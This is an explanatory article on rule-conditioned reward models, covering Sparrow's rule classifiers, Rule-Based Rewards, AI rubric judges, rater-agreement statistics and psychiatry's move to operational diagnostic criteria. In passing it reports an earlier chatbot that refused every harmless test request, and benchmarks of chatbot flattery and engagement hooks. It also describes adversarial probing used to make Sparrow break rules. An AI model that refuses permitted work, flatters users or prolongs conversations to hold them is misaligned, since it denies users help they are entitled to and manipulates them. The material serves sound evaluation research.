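# Rater disagreement about rule violations and the limits it sets on rule-conditioned reward models

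## What is a rule-conditioned reward model?

A rule-conditioned reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a written rule and a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and outputs the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. Developers use that probability as a training signal, giving the chatbot less reward for responses that probably break a rule, so such responses become rarer during training. The reward model learns what counts as a violation from raters, who may be people or other AI systems. Raters often disagree, which adds errors to the labels that developers use to train and test the model. These errors limit both how accurate the model can be and how much accuracy developers can demonstrate. Psychiatrists had the same problem when they disagreed about how to diagnose the same patients, and they responded by adopting operational criteria, which are explicit conditions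 for when a diagnosis applies.

### Why training needs a reward model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which each response the model produces receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. A simple program can compute the reward in chess, because the rules determine who won, but it can't compute whether an answer about somebody's pension was helpful. People can judge that, though a training run produces far more responses than they could grade. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a separate model to them, called the reward model, and use its predictions as the reward for the other responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models proxy objectives,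 because training pushes the language model towards high scores from the reward model and only indirectly towards what people want.

The most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j:

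P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a predicted probability of one half of preferring either one. If one response leads by 2 points, the probability that the rater prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Each response's score combines everything raters liked or disliked, so a low score could mean that the response was rude, wrong or full of stock tips. A rule-conditioned reward model separates these faults by giving a score for each rule.

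### Sparrow

The standard early example is Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind that could search Google. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes its training. Sparrow is now outdated, but its method is simple and well documented, and people supplied its violation labels.

The team began by writing 23 short rules. Some concerned harm ("Do not make statements which are threatening"), some concerned false claims, such as pretending to have a body, and a few concerned usefulness, such as staying on topic. Each rule had to make sense on its own, so that a rater could apply it without reading the other 22. The team consulted an in-house legal expert on the wording of the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. The financial rule is "Do not offer financial advice", followed by a note in brackets that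 "it is ok to answer general questions about investment".

That rule is hard to apply in some cases. The exception clearly covers an answer to a user who asks what a bond is, and the chatbot clearly breaks the rule if a user asks whether to sell the family home to buy one company's shares and it recommends doing so. But suppose a user mentions being thirty with some spare savings and asks what people in that position usually do, and the chatbot replies that many of them buy low-cost index funds. One careful rater could call this general information, and another could call it thinly disguised advice.

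To collect labels, the team showed each participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, which the team called adversarial probing. The participant then rated the outcome on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team merged the two "break" answers into one label and the two "follow" answers into another, and discarded the "unsure" ratings, which removed some of the most doubtful cases. Participants were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. They completed a tutorial first, and for rule rating the team kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Probing produced 14,576 dialogues. The financial-advice rule received 1,013 ratings, of which 16% were violations.

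Targeting one rule at a time helped cover harms that people might otherwise neglect. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to probe for harm in general, few tried to extract financial advice, even though the instructions listed it as an example.

The team then trained a classifier, r(x, y), to estimate the probability that Sparrow broke rule y at any point in dialogue x. The classifier was a copy of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla with its upper layers retrained. Its input was a fixed template containing the dialogue and the rule, followed by a question about whether Sparrow had followed the rule. Training raised the probability of whichever answer, Yes or No, matched the rater's label. Because the rule is part of the input, one classifier serves all the rules, and what it learns about one rule can help with another.

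In reinforcement learning, the team combined the rule scores with scores from preference reward models of the kind described above:

reward = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

The rule scores here are higher when a response follows a rule, so they rise as r falls. The team rescaled both parts before adding them because a preference score, unlike a probability, has no natural upper limit. The rule part is an average, so a classifier error about one rule is divided by the number of rules before it affects the reward.

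After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a given rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules to spare its raters. It suspected that search results also contributed, because they often convincingly supported answers on medical or financial topics.

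Glaese and colleagues tested whether conditioning on the rule helped by comparing a rule-conditioned classifier with an ordinary safety classifier. Both used the same 538 dialogues, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The ordinary classifier never received a rule and learned only whether a dialogue broke any rule. To get a comparable prediction from the rule-conditioned classifier, the team took its highest probability across all the rules.

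The team scored both by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dialogue with a violation than to a randomly chosen dialogue without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Rule-conditioned classifier | Ordinary safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
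| All of the training set | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of the training set | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-conditioned classifier trained on half the data still beat the ordinary classifier trained on all of it. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, because the rule-conditioned classifier answered in words, which draws on the language model's existing ability to answer questions, while the ordinary classifier used a newly added output layer. The test set also had only about 160 dialogues. Two raters judged each dialogue against each rule, and the team counted a violation if either rater reported one. The classifier's AUC of 0.85 therefore measures how well it matched the stricter of the two judgments in each case.

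### From human raters to AI judges

Most later systems replace the human rater, wholly or partly, with a language model. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are an important step in that direction. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) motivate the method by arguing that human raters fall back on their own habits when instructions leave gaps. For example, some of OpenAI's raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

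Their method splits a policy into small yes/no statements called propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the response criticises the user's values. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. A linear formula then weights the probabilities, adds them up, and adds the total to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

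total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most φ terms are the probability of a single proposition, though some combine several, and each w is a weight. A fitting procedure chooses the weights so that good responses outrank bad ones under the policy. The main human input came from the researchers, who labelled 518 responses by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels. The largest grading model agreed with those labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

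In human evaluation, a chatbot trained this way avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. A chatbot trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases and needless refusals in 84.7%, so the rules gave a better balance than human labels but not more safety. An earlier chatbot trained on the human labels had refused every harmless request in the test set because too few examples showed that such refusals are bad. The researchers corrected the data before training the version compared here. Mu and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour that divides into explicit, easy-to-judge propositions. An apology is easy to spot, but it is harder to judge whether a remark about index funds amounts to financial advice, and splitting that question into smaller ones would require somebody to decide what advice consists of.

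Since then the written standard has grown from a few rules to whole documents. Many systems now use a rubric, a list of written criteria for scoring a response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric "atomic" when each criterion is a minimal yes/no proposition, and they place Rule-Based Rewards in that class. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way of teaching models the text of safety specifications directly. Its reinforcement-learning stage used a reward model with access to those specifications, according to the passage quoted by thezvi in *On Deliberative Alignment*. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items. They used 89 of these in their experiments, with a weighted sum of the item scores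 as the reward. The model they were training also produced the scores. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a "constitution judge" to supply the reward on some prompts and a helpfulness judge on others.

The scoring method has changed less than the rule documents. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes asking a language model whether a response follows a given rule, then taking the probability of Yes minus the probability of No as the score. Asking for a number between 0 and 1 had worked poorly because the model nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small classifier that takes a yes/no question and a piece of content and outputs a probability. This is almost exactly Sparrow's arrangement, except that the classifier is meant to filter content, not to train a chatbot.

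AI judges still have difficulty with exceptions like the one in the financial-advice rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a conversation and a written policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when no rule affected another. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules could waive or tighten others, and to 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts. These scores are low partly because a judge has to be right about every rule in a policy. The policies average about 20 rules, and a judge that was right about each rule 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is more informative, because it came from adding dependencies between rules to the same conversations.

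### Agreement, reliability and validity

Raters' consistency matters if their labels are to teach a model what a violation is. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing give the same result. The obvious way to check the reliability of violation labels is to have two raters label the same dialogues and calculate the raw agreement, which is the share of dialogues on which they agree.

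Raw agreement can flatter. When violations are uncommon, two raters who say "no violation" nearly every time will match nearly every time, even if neither has read the dialogues. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. Its best-known measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater labeled at random but marked violations at the same overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

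Suppose two raters each label 100 dialogues against the financial-advice rule and each finds 16 violations, which is the rate in Sparrow's data. The split in the table is invented for illustration.

| | Rater B: violation | Rater B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: violation | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Rater A: no violation | 5 | 79 | 84 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The raters agree on 11 + 79 = 90 dialogues, so pₒ is 0.90. Both would say "violation" by chance with probability 0.16 × 0.16 and "no violation" with probability 0.84 × 0.84. These probabilities add up to a pₑ of 0.731. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731), or 0.63.

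At the same raw agreement, kappa is lower for a rarer violation. In Sparrow's data, the rule against legal advice had a violation rate of 8%. If two raters each find 8 violations in 100 dialogues and again disagree on 10 dialogues, they agree on 3 violations and 87 clean dialogues. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement rises to 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853, and kappa drops to 0.32. For the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, which had a violation rate of 41%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.79.

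Kappa falls because the raters agree less about which dialogues contain violations. Under the financial rule, when rater A reports a violation, rater B confirms it 11 times out of 16. Under the legal rule, B confirms it 3 times out of 8, so most reported violations are disputed, and the 90% agreement comes almost entirely from dialogues in which neither rater reported a violation. Sparrow's violation rates also come largely from dialogues with people who were trying to cause violations. Violations should be rarer in ordinary use, which would make raw agreement even less informative.

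Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but also works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with graded scales. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the financial-advice table, alpha is 0.63, the same as kappa. Glaese and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.53 for Sparrow's raters on whether a dialogue had broken any specific harm rule.

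None of these measures shows whether the raters are right. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, which for a rule is the purpose it was written for. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI judge and its rubric together as a measuring instrument, and states that "agreement is not validity". In its example, a rubric asks for answers that are helpful, factual and clear, and a judge gives a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. Several judges could all make that mistake. The same could happen with the financial-advice rule if a company told its raters to mark a violation whenever a response contains the word "invest". The raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would flag the general questions that the exception permits and pass a response that told a retired user, without using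 the word, to put a whole pension into gold.

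## How often do raters disagree about whether a rule was broken?

In a 2026 benchmark of chatbot behaviour, two people who judged the same response against the same written requirement disagreed on one response in eight. AI judges from different companies disagree more often, on between one response in seven and one in three. These rates vary greatly with the rule, the responses and the raters, and a study's design can affect the disagreement rate it reports as much as the raters do.

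### Sparrow's raters

Glaese and colleagues tested whether people agree more about specific rules than about a vague one. They collected 1,078 dialogues with the chatbot from which they later trained Sparrow. In each of the 538 dialogues from the classifier comparison, a participant tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the other 540, participants tried to make it break a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". For every rule, including the general one, two other raters independently judged each dialogue. To avoid fatigue, no rater judged more than five rules for one dialogue.

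The team again dropped the "unsure" answers and merged the answers about specific harm rules into a single label. Alpha was 0.53 for this merged label (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general harm rule (0.29 to 0.46).

This is imperfect evidence that precise wording produces agreement, because the labels for the individual rules were merged. Suppose the chatbot calls a user "a typical lazy student". If one rater marks only an insult and another marks only a stereotype, they disagree about both rules, but their merged labels match. The merged label also combined answers from more than one person, since there were more than five harm rules, too many for a single rater to cover, while the general rule needed only one person's answer. Merging can also lower agreement, because one careless "yes" on any rule turns the whole label into a violation.

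The two labels also cover different things. Sparrow's harm rules forbid the chatbot from claiming to have a body or a human life story. Such claims are easy to spot, but a rater who is asked only about harm may not count them. A cleaner test would give raters two wordings of the same rule and keep everything else the same.

Agreement varied widely from rule to rule. Agreement on the general harm rule was mid-range, so raters agreed less about some specific rules than about this vague one. Agreement was low on the rule against microaggressions, which are subtle slights against members of a group. Glaese and colleagues suggested that better instructions or training might help with such rules.

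Judging violations was not obviously harder than the more common task of picking the best response. Raters choosing among three responses agreed 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44.

### Human raters in 2026

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as human, grow attached to them or keep talking for longer than they need to. Its benchmark has nine requirements, including bans on unsolicited flattery and on "engagement hooks", which are tactics for prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

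To check the labels, three pairs of annotators judged 30 responses per pair, each against one requirement. The annotators agreed on 88.9% of the 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. Kappa for the separate pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, but the number of responses they agreed on differed by at most four (25, 26 and 29 out of 30).

A second study used 180 new responses, 20 for each requirement. Overall agreement was similar, at 86.7% with a kappa of 0.73. Annotators agreed on 19 of 20 responses for three requirements, including the one against inventing personal information such as a home or a hobby. They agreed on only 15 of 20 for "intentional human speech", which covers fake hesitations and very casual phrasing meant to make the chatbot seem human. To judge that requirement, a rater has to infer the purpose of a style from the text. But each requirement had only 20 responses, so a single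 disagreement changes its agreement rate by five percentage points.

Specialists judging professional conduct also disagreed fairly often. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI assistants help professionals such as notaries and auditors breach their codes of ethics. Three specialists judged whether each of 1,860 answers conflicted with a clause from one of these codes, and could also choose "partly" or "unclear". All three gave the same label for 75.0% of the answers.

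How a developer settles such disputes can considerably change the measured violation rate. Anichkov and colleagues used three methods to calculate the share of 660 answers to harmless requests that broke the clause. It was 13.6% when an adjudicator's label counted, 18.9% when the majority decided and the adjudicator only broke ties, and 21.3% when every individual rating counted. The last figure is more than 50% higher than the first, although the answers and the specialists' ratings were the same.

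The specialists also rated the quality of the test requests, mainly whether they were plausible for the profession. The pair that agreed least matched on 94.9% of items, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa falls when labels are rare, and this case is extreme because 98.2% of the ratings were the same.

### Why these figures cannot be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from an alpha of 0.53 and a kappa of 0.76 that Huang's annotators were better than Sparrow's, or that their rules were clearer. Part of the problem is the choice of coefficient. For their main comparisons, Anichkov and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If both raters answer "yes" to a share π of the items, the two estimates are:

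kappa: pₑ = π² + (1 − π)²

AC1: pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

As "yes" answers become rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both coefficients for a criterion called "Complete", where annotators answered "yes" in 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. Those values imply a raw agreement of about 88%, almost the same as in EUDAIMONIA's first study, where the labels were closer to an even split. AC1 for that study would be about 0.79, assuming that both annotators in a pair said "yes" equally often.

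| Human labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUDAIMONIA, first study | 88.9% | 0.76 | about 0.79 |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, "Complete" | about 88% | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Kappa puts EUDAIMONIA far ahead, and AC1 puts it slightly behind.

The studies would be hard to compare even if they used the same coefficient, because they also gave their raters different material. Glaese and colleagues discarded "unsure" answers, which probably removed many of the hardest cases, while the TenetBench specialists could record their doubts and had to match on them to count as agreeing. The specialists also saw the same description of how each request was meant to threaten the clause, which may have raised their agreement.

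Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, mainly because different people had annotated them. The task did not involve rule violations, but there is little reason to expect violation labels to be different.

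### AI judges

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges OpenAI's full Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and asked whether responses from those models complied with it. Answers of "non-compliant" or "ambiguous" counted as flags. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

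The researchers designed the requests to force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving a balanced picture. Agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher. That study's judges are also more than a year old. Huang and colleagues used newer ones, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them one requirement at a time. On 89,866 verdicts, pairs of judges agreed between 74.3% and 86.4% of the time, with kappas from 0.49 to 0.72. These judges still ranked the tested chatbots in nearly the same order, so their disagreement about single responses affected comparisons between models much less.

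The results for separate requirements are more revealing, and the table gives kappas for four of them. Kappas involving people come from the 180 responses in the second human study, and those for pairs of AI judges come from the much larger set. Each range covers the three AI judges or the three pairs.

| Requirement | Two people | A person and an AI judge | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated personal information | 0.90 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.70–0.78 |
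| Flattery tone | 0.76 | 0.33–0.44 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Engagement hooks | 0.90 | 0.18–0.66 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Intentional human speech | 0.47 | 0.30–0.65 | 0.24–0.55 |

On flattery, the AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed poorly with people. The human sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the judges apply a similar standard for excessive praise, one that differs from the annotators'. A developer who checked only agreement among AI judges would miss this difference.

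AI judges can also give inconsistent verdicts on the same content. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated chatbot answers into five languages and asked six judges whether each version was safe. In the group of answers about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched less often, 80.0% of the time, but its alpha was higher, at 0.58.

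### The same rule, alone and among others

A judge's verdict on a rule can also depend on which other rules it reads. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, reduced OpenAI's Model Spec to 57 short rules, such as "Do not lie" and "Be warm". Six AI judges applied them to 500 conversations. Each judge assessed every rule both in a request that contained only that rule and in a single request that contained all 57 and required a verdict on each. The team made each request five times and averaged the results.

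Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw the whole ruleset instead of one rule at a time. The judge almost always found fewer violations with the whole ruleset. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot gives a dose and says that in the parent's position it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it saw the full ruleset.

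Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational". But the judges also became more lenient about some of the rules OpenAI ranks highest, including one that requires a model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

The experiment does not establish which verdicts were right. Other rules can properly narrow a rule, so a judge given only "Be concise and conversational" may mark a long answer as a violation even when the user needed the length. Making the ranking of the rules explicit made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

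Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict on a ruleset with the verdict implied by its separate answers, counting the ruleset as broken if any rule was. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected because each added rule is another chance for error. A judge that wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time would, over 57 independent requests, report at least one in 44% of conversations that broke no rules. The comparison of single rules doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that context changes the verdict.

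Labels from a judge who reads one rule are therefore not interchangeable with labels from a judge who reads the whole document. A developer who mixed them would train a rule-conditioned reward model on two standards.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two raters can give conflicting labels for four main reasons. One of them may have overlooked something, or may lack a fact needed to judge the case. They may interpret the rule differently. Or they may interpret it the same way but require different amounts of evidence before reporting a violation. A developer can rarely identify the cause from yes/no labels alone, but can collect other data that would reveal it.

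Slips of attention show up when a rater judges the same response twice. A rater who missed a sentence the first time will often catch it the second time, while a rater with a settled view of the rule will give the same answer again. People need an interval between the two ratings, or they may remember their first answer. AI judgments are easy to repeat. Anichkov and colleagues ran their judge three times on 300 answers and its verdicts never changed, so random variation can explain little of its disagreement with the specialists. However, a judge with consistent verdicts could still be overlooking the same sentence every time.

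To check whether missing information caused a disagreement, the developer can supply the missing fact and ask both raters again. Glaese and colleagues reported that their raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a statement. Under the financial-advice rule, a remark about index funds might seem general to a rater who has read only the last message, and personal to one who has read the user's earlier account of their savings. If both read the whole conversation and still disagree, the disagreement has another cause.

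Different readings of a rule are easiest to see in raters' explanations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a user asked how a bank decides whether to approve loans, and the chatbot replied with a simplified example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the reply compliant because the example was educational. o3 called the reply financial advice and found a violation because it had no disclaimer. In a broader disagreement reported by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers in the regulated-advice group unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges were far more permissive.

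Zhang and colleagues concluded from their own checks that most disagreements between their judges came from interpreting the rules differently rather than overlooking something. The judges' explanations support this, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. A stronger test would be to ask each rater about the disputed point as a general question, such as whether a worked example without a disclaimer counts as financial advice. If different interpretations cause the disagreement, each rater's answer should predict how they label new responses of that type.

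Different thresholds are harder to detect from explanations, because both raters may cite the same rule and the same sentence. Graded ratings are more useful, because they can show that two raters put the responses in the same order from mildest to worst but draw the line at different points. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI grader that scores compliance from 1 to 7 and counts only 6 and 7 as compliant. A second grader that scored everything one point higher would pass the responses that the first scored 5, and the yes/no labels would not show how closely the two agreed.

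Even with yes/no labels, the direction of disagreements gives a clue about whether two raters differ only in threshold. If they do, the stricter rater should flag everything the more lenient one flags, and more. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of responses, and their flag rates differed by 12.6 percentage points, so Claude alone flagged 22.5% of responses and o3 alone flagged 9.9%. A stricter threshold for Claude cannot explain the responses that only o3 flagged. o3 and Gemini had almost equal flag rates, so each flagged about the same share of responses that the other did not.

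EUDAIMONIA's requirement on engagement hooks shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3%. Together with their kappa of 0.39, these rates imply that GPT-5.4 flagged nearly everything Claude did and about another 30% of responses. GPT-5.4 could have a lower threshold, or it could read the requirement more widely, for instance by counting every closing offer of further help as a hook. Huang and colleagues had revised the wording until Claude's verdicts matched their own understanding of each requirement, and they note that other judges may read the same words differently. Graded scores would help decide between the two explanations, because a wider reading should move responses with closing offers up GPT-5.4's ranking, while a lower threshold should leave the ranking unchanged.

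At OpenAI, according to Guo and Wolfe, people label sample responses as compliant or not, and reviewers examine every case in which the grader's verdict differs from the human label. The reviewers decide whether the fault lies in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it, or the label. This catches slips and misreadings, but it treats every disagreement as somebody's error. Two raters who weigh the index-fund reply in the same way but draw the line between compliance and violation in different places may not have made an error, and the reviewers can settle that case only by choosing where the line should go.

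## How did psychiatry try to make diagnosis reliable?

Psychiatrists in the 1950s and 1960s often gave the same patient different diagnoses. Researchers traced much of the disagreement to vague definitions, which left each psychiatrist to decide what a diagnosis covered. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association replaced these definitions with explicit criteria. Researchers also developed structured interviews so that clinicians would apply the criteria to the same information.

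### Low agreement in the 1950s and 1960s

Psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry in the mid-twentieth century, and many analysts thought a diagnosis had little bearing on treatment, so researchers rarely checked whether psychiatrists agreed. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) reviews the studies that did. In one, ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases, and a second opinion matched the first 57% of the time. In another, pairs of psychiatrists examined 426 patients in state hospitals and agreed on the specific diagnosis about half the time. A study of 90 outpatients found 63% agreement. The same rates would mean even lower reliability for violation labels, because raters who answer only yes or no agree by chance far more often than psychiatrists who choose among dozens of diagnoses.

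*Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck et al., 1962) reports that pairs of psychiatrists who examined 153 patients independently agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. When both felt certain, they agreed in 81%, which suggests how much Sparrow's developers may have raised agreement by discarding "unsure" ratings. When both psychiatrists named an alternative diagnosis as well as a preferred one, they had at least one diagnosis in common in 82% of cases, so many disagreements were about which of two plausible diagnoses to put first.

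The psychiatrists also rated the depth of each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and their ratings fell within one point of each other in 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two people picking points at random would come that close 62.5% of the time.

### The US–UK Diagnostic Project

Hospital statistics showed a larger discrepancy between countries. According to *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, the rate of first admissions for schizophrenia, a severe illness that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales. The rate for manic-depressive illness, which involves episodes of deep depression or of mania (abnormally high mood and energy), was nine times higher in England and Wales.

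The US–UK Diagnostic Project tried to find out whether the two countries had different patients or their psychiatrists gave similar patients different diagnoses. Gurland's overview of the project describes three methods: interviews with hospital patients aged 20 to 59, videotapes that psychiatrists in both countries rated, and a systematic examination of case records.

The project's own psychiatrists interviewed patients using a semi-structured format, which sets the topics but lets the interviewer follow up on answers. They then made diagnoses independently of the hospitals. If the national difference came from the patients, it should have been as clear in the project's diagnoses as in the hospitals'.

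Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital. The researchers' own diagnoses of the two groups were more alike than the hospitals' diagnoses, so part of the difference between the hospitals' diagnoses came from their psychiatrists. But the researchers concluded that the patients also differed.

*Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* (Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues, 1970) also compared samples from public hospitals in New York and London. It found that New York staff tended to diagnose schizophrenia in all kinds of patients except those with alcoholism, drug addiction or a physical brain disorder. London staff diagnosed some kinds of patients mainly with schizophrenia and others mainly with depression or mania. Two New York psychiatrists might therefore have agreed often simply because both diagnosed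 most patients with schizophrenia, and only a comparison with outsiders revealed how broadly they used that diagnosis.

The clearest evidence about the cause came from Kendell and colleagues (1971), who showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about the diagnoses of some patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and much of what they called mania, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

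The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two countries defined schizophrenia differently, although psychiatrists who expect to see a disorder may also notice more signs of it. Neither the patients nor the interviewing could explain the difference, because everyone in these audiences saw the same patient answer the same questions. Careless viewing is also an unlikely explanation, since random mistakes would not have pushed American diagnoses consistently towards schizophrenia. The recordings could not show which country's definition was better.

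*Toward Reformulating the Diagnosis of Schizophrenia* attributes American clinicians' broad use of the diagnosis partly to vague definitions in the country's early diagnostic manuals. These definitions left clinicians so much discretion that schizophrenia became the usual diagnosis for any psychosis without an obvious physical cause.

### Locating the source of disagreement

In 1962, Ward, Beck and colleagues had already studied why psychiatrists disagreed. Aboraya and colleagues report that one experienced psychiatrist interviewed a patient, and a second psychiatrist interviewed the patient again after a few minutes' rest. The two then met, compared their diagnoses and worked out why they had disagreed.

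| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The patient was inconsistent | 5% |
| A psychiatrist was inconsistent | 32.5% |
| The classification was inadequate | 62.5% |

The share of disagreements attributed to patients is probably low because patients had only a few minutes in which to change. The share attributed to the classification may be too high, because the psychiatrists were explaining their own disagreements and could more comfortably blame the official definitions than their own interviewing. The sample may also have been small, since the percentages would fit as few as 40 disagreements. But the later videotape study, which did not depend on psychiatrists' explanations, also pointed to the definitions.

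Robert Spitzer, who later led the revision of the American diagnostic manual, and two colleagues divided the causes more finely, into five sources of variance:

- Subject variance arises when a patient has different conditions at different times, such as drunkenness on admission and delirium from alcohol withdrawal several days later.
- Occasion variance arises when a patient is at different stages of one condition. One psychiatrist might meet a manic-depressive patient during a depression, and another might meet the same patient during a mania.
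- Information variance arises when psychiatrists know different things about the patient, perhaps because only one of them spoke to the family.
- Observation variance arises when psychiatrists receive the same information but notice or interpret different things. One might hear a patient's speech as incoherent and another might find it merely odd.
- Criterion variance arises when psychiatrists use different rules to turn the symptoms into a diagnosis.

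Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) named criterion variance as the largest source of unreliability. Better interviewing would not remove it, because two psychiatrists can agree about every symptom and still disagree about whether those symptoms amount to schizophrenia.

### From descriptions to criteria

The second edition of the American manual, DSM-II (1968), described each disorder in a short paragraph. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, quote its definition of depressive neurosis, "an excessive reaction of depression" to an inner conflict or to an event such as the loss of a loved one or a treasured possession. They expect one diagnostician to consider depression after the loss of a favourite cat excessive and another to find that idea absurd. Clinicians judged how closely a patient resembled the description, which was easy to do,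 according to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* (Hasin, 2003).

The alternative came from the psychiatry department at Washington University in St Louis, one of the few major American departments that took diagnosis seriously. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) draws on the memories of two people involved. In 1967 a trainee, John Feighner, proposed a review of research on diagnosis. The group writing it found the existing concepts incomplete or vague and gradually began writing its own criteria, which it published in 1972 for 15 conditions. The Feighner criteria listed the symptoms a patient had to have and, for many disorders, the symptoms that ruled the diagnosis out.

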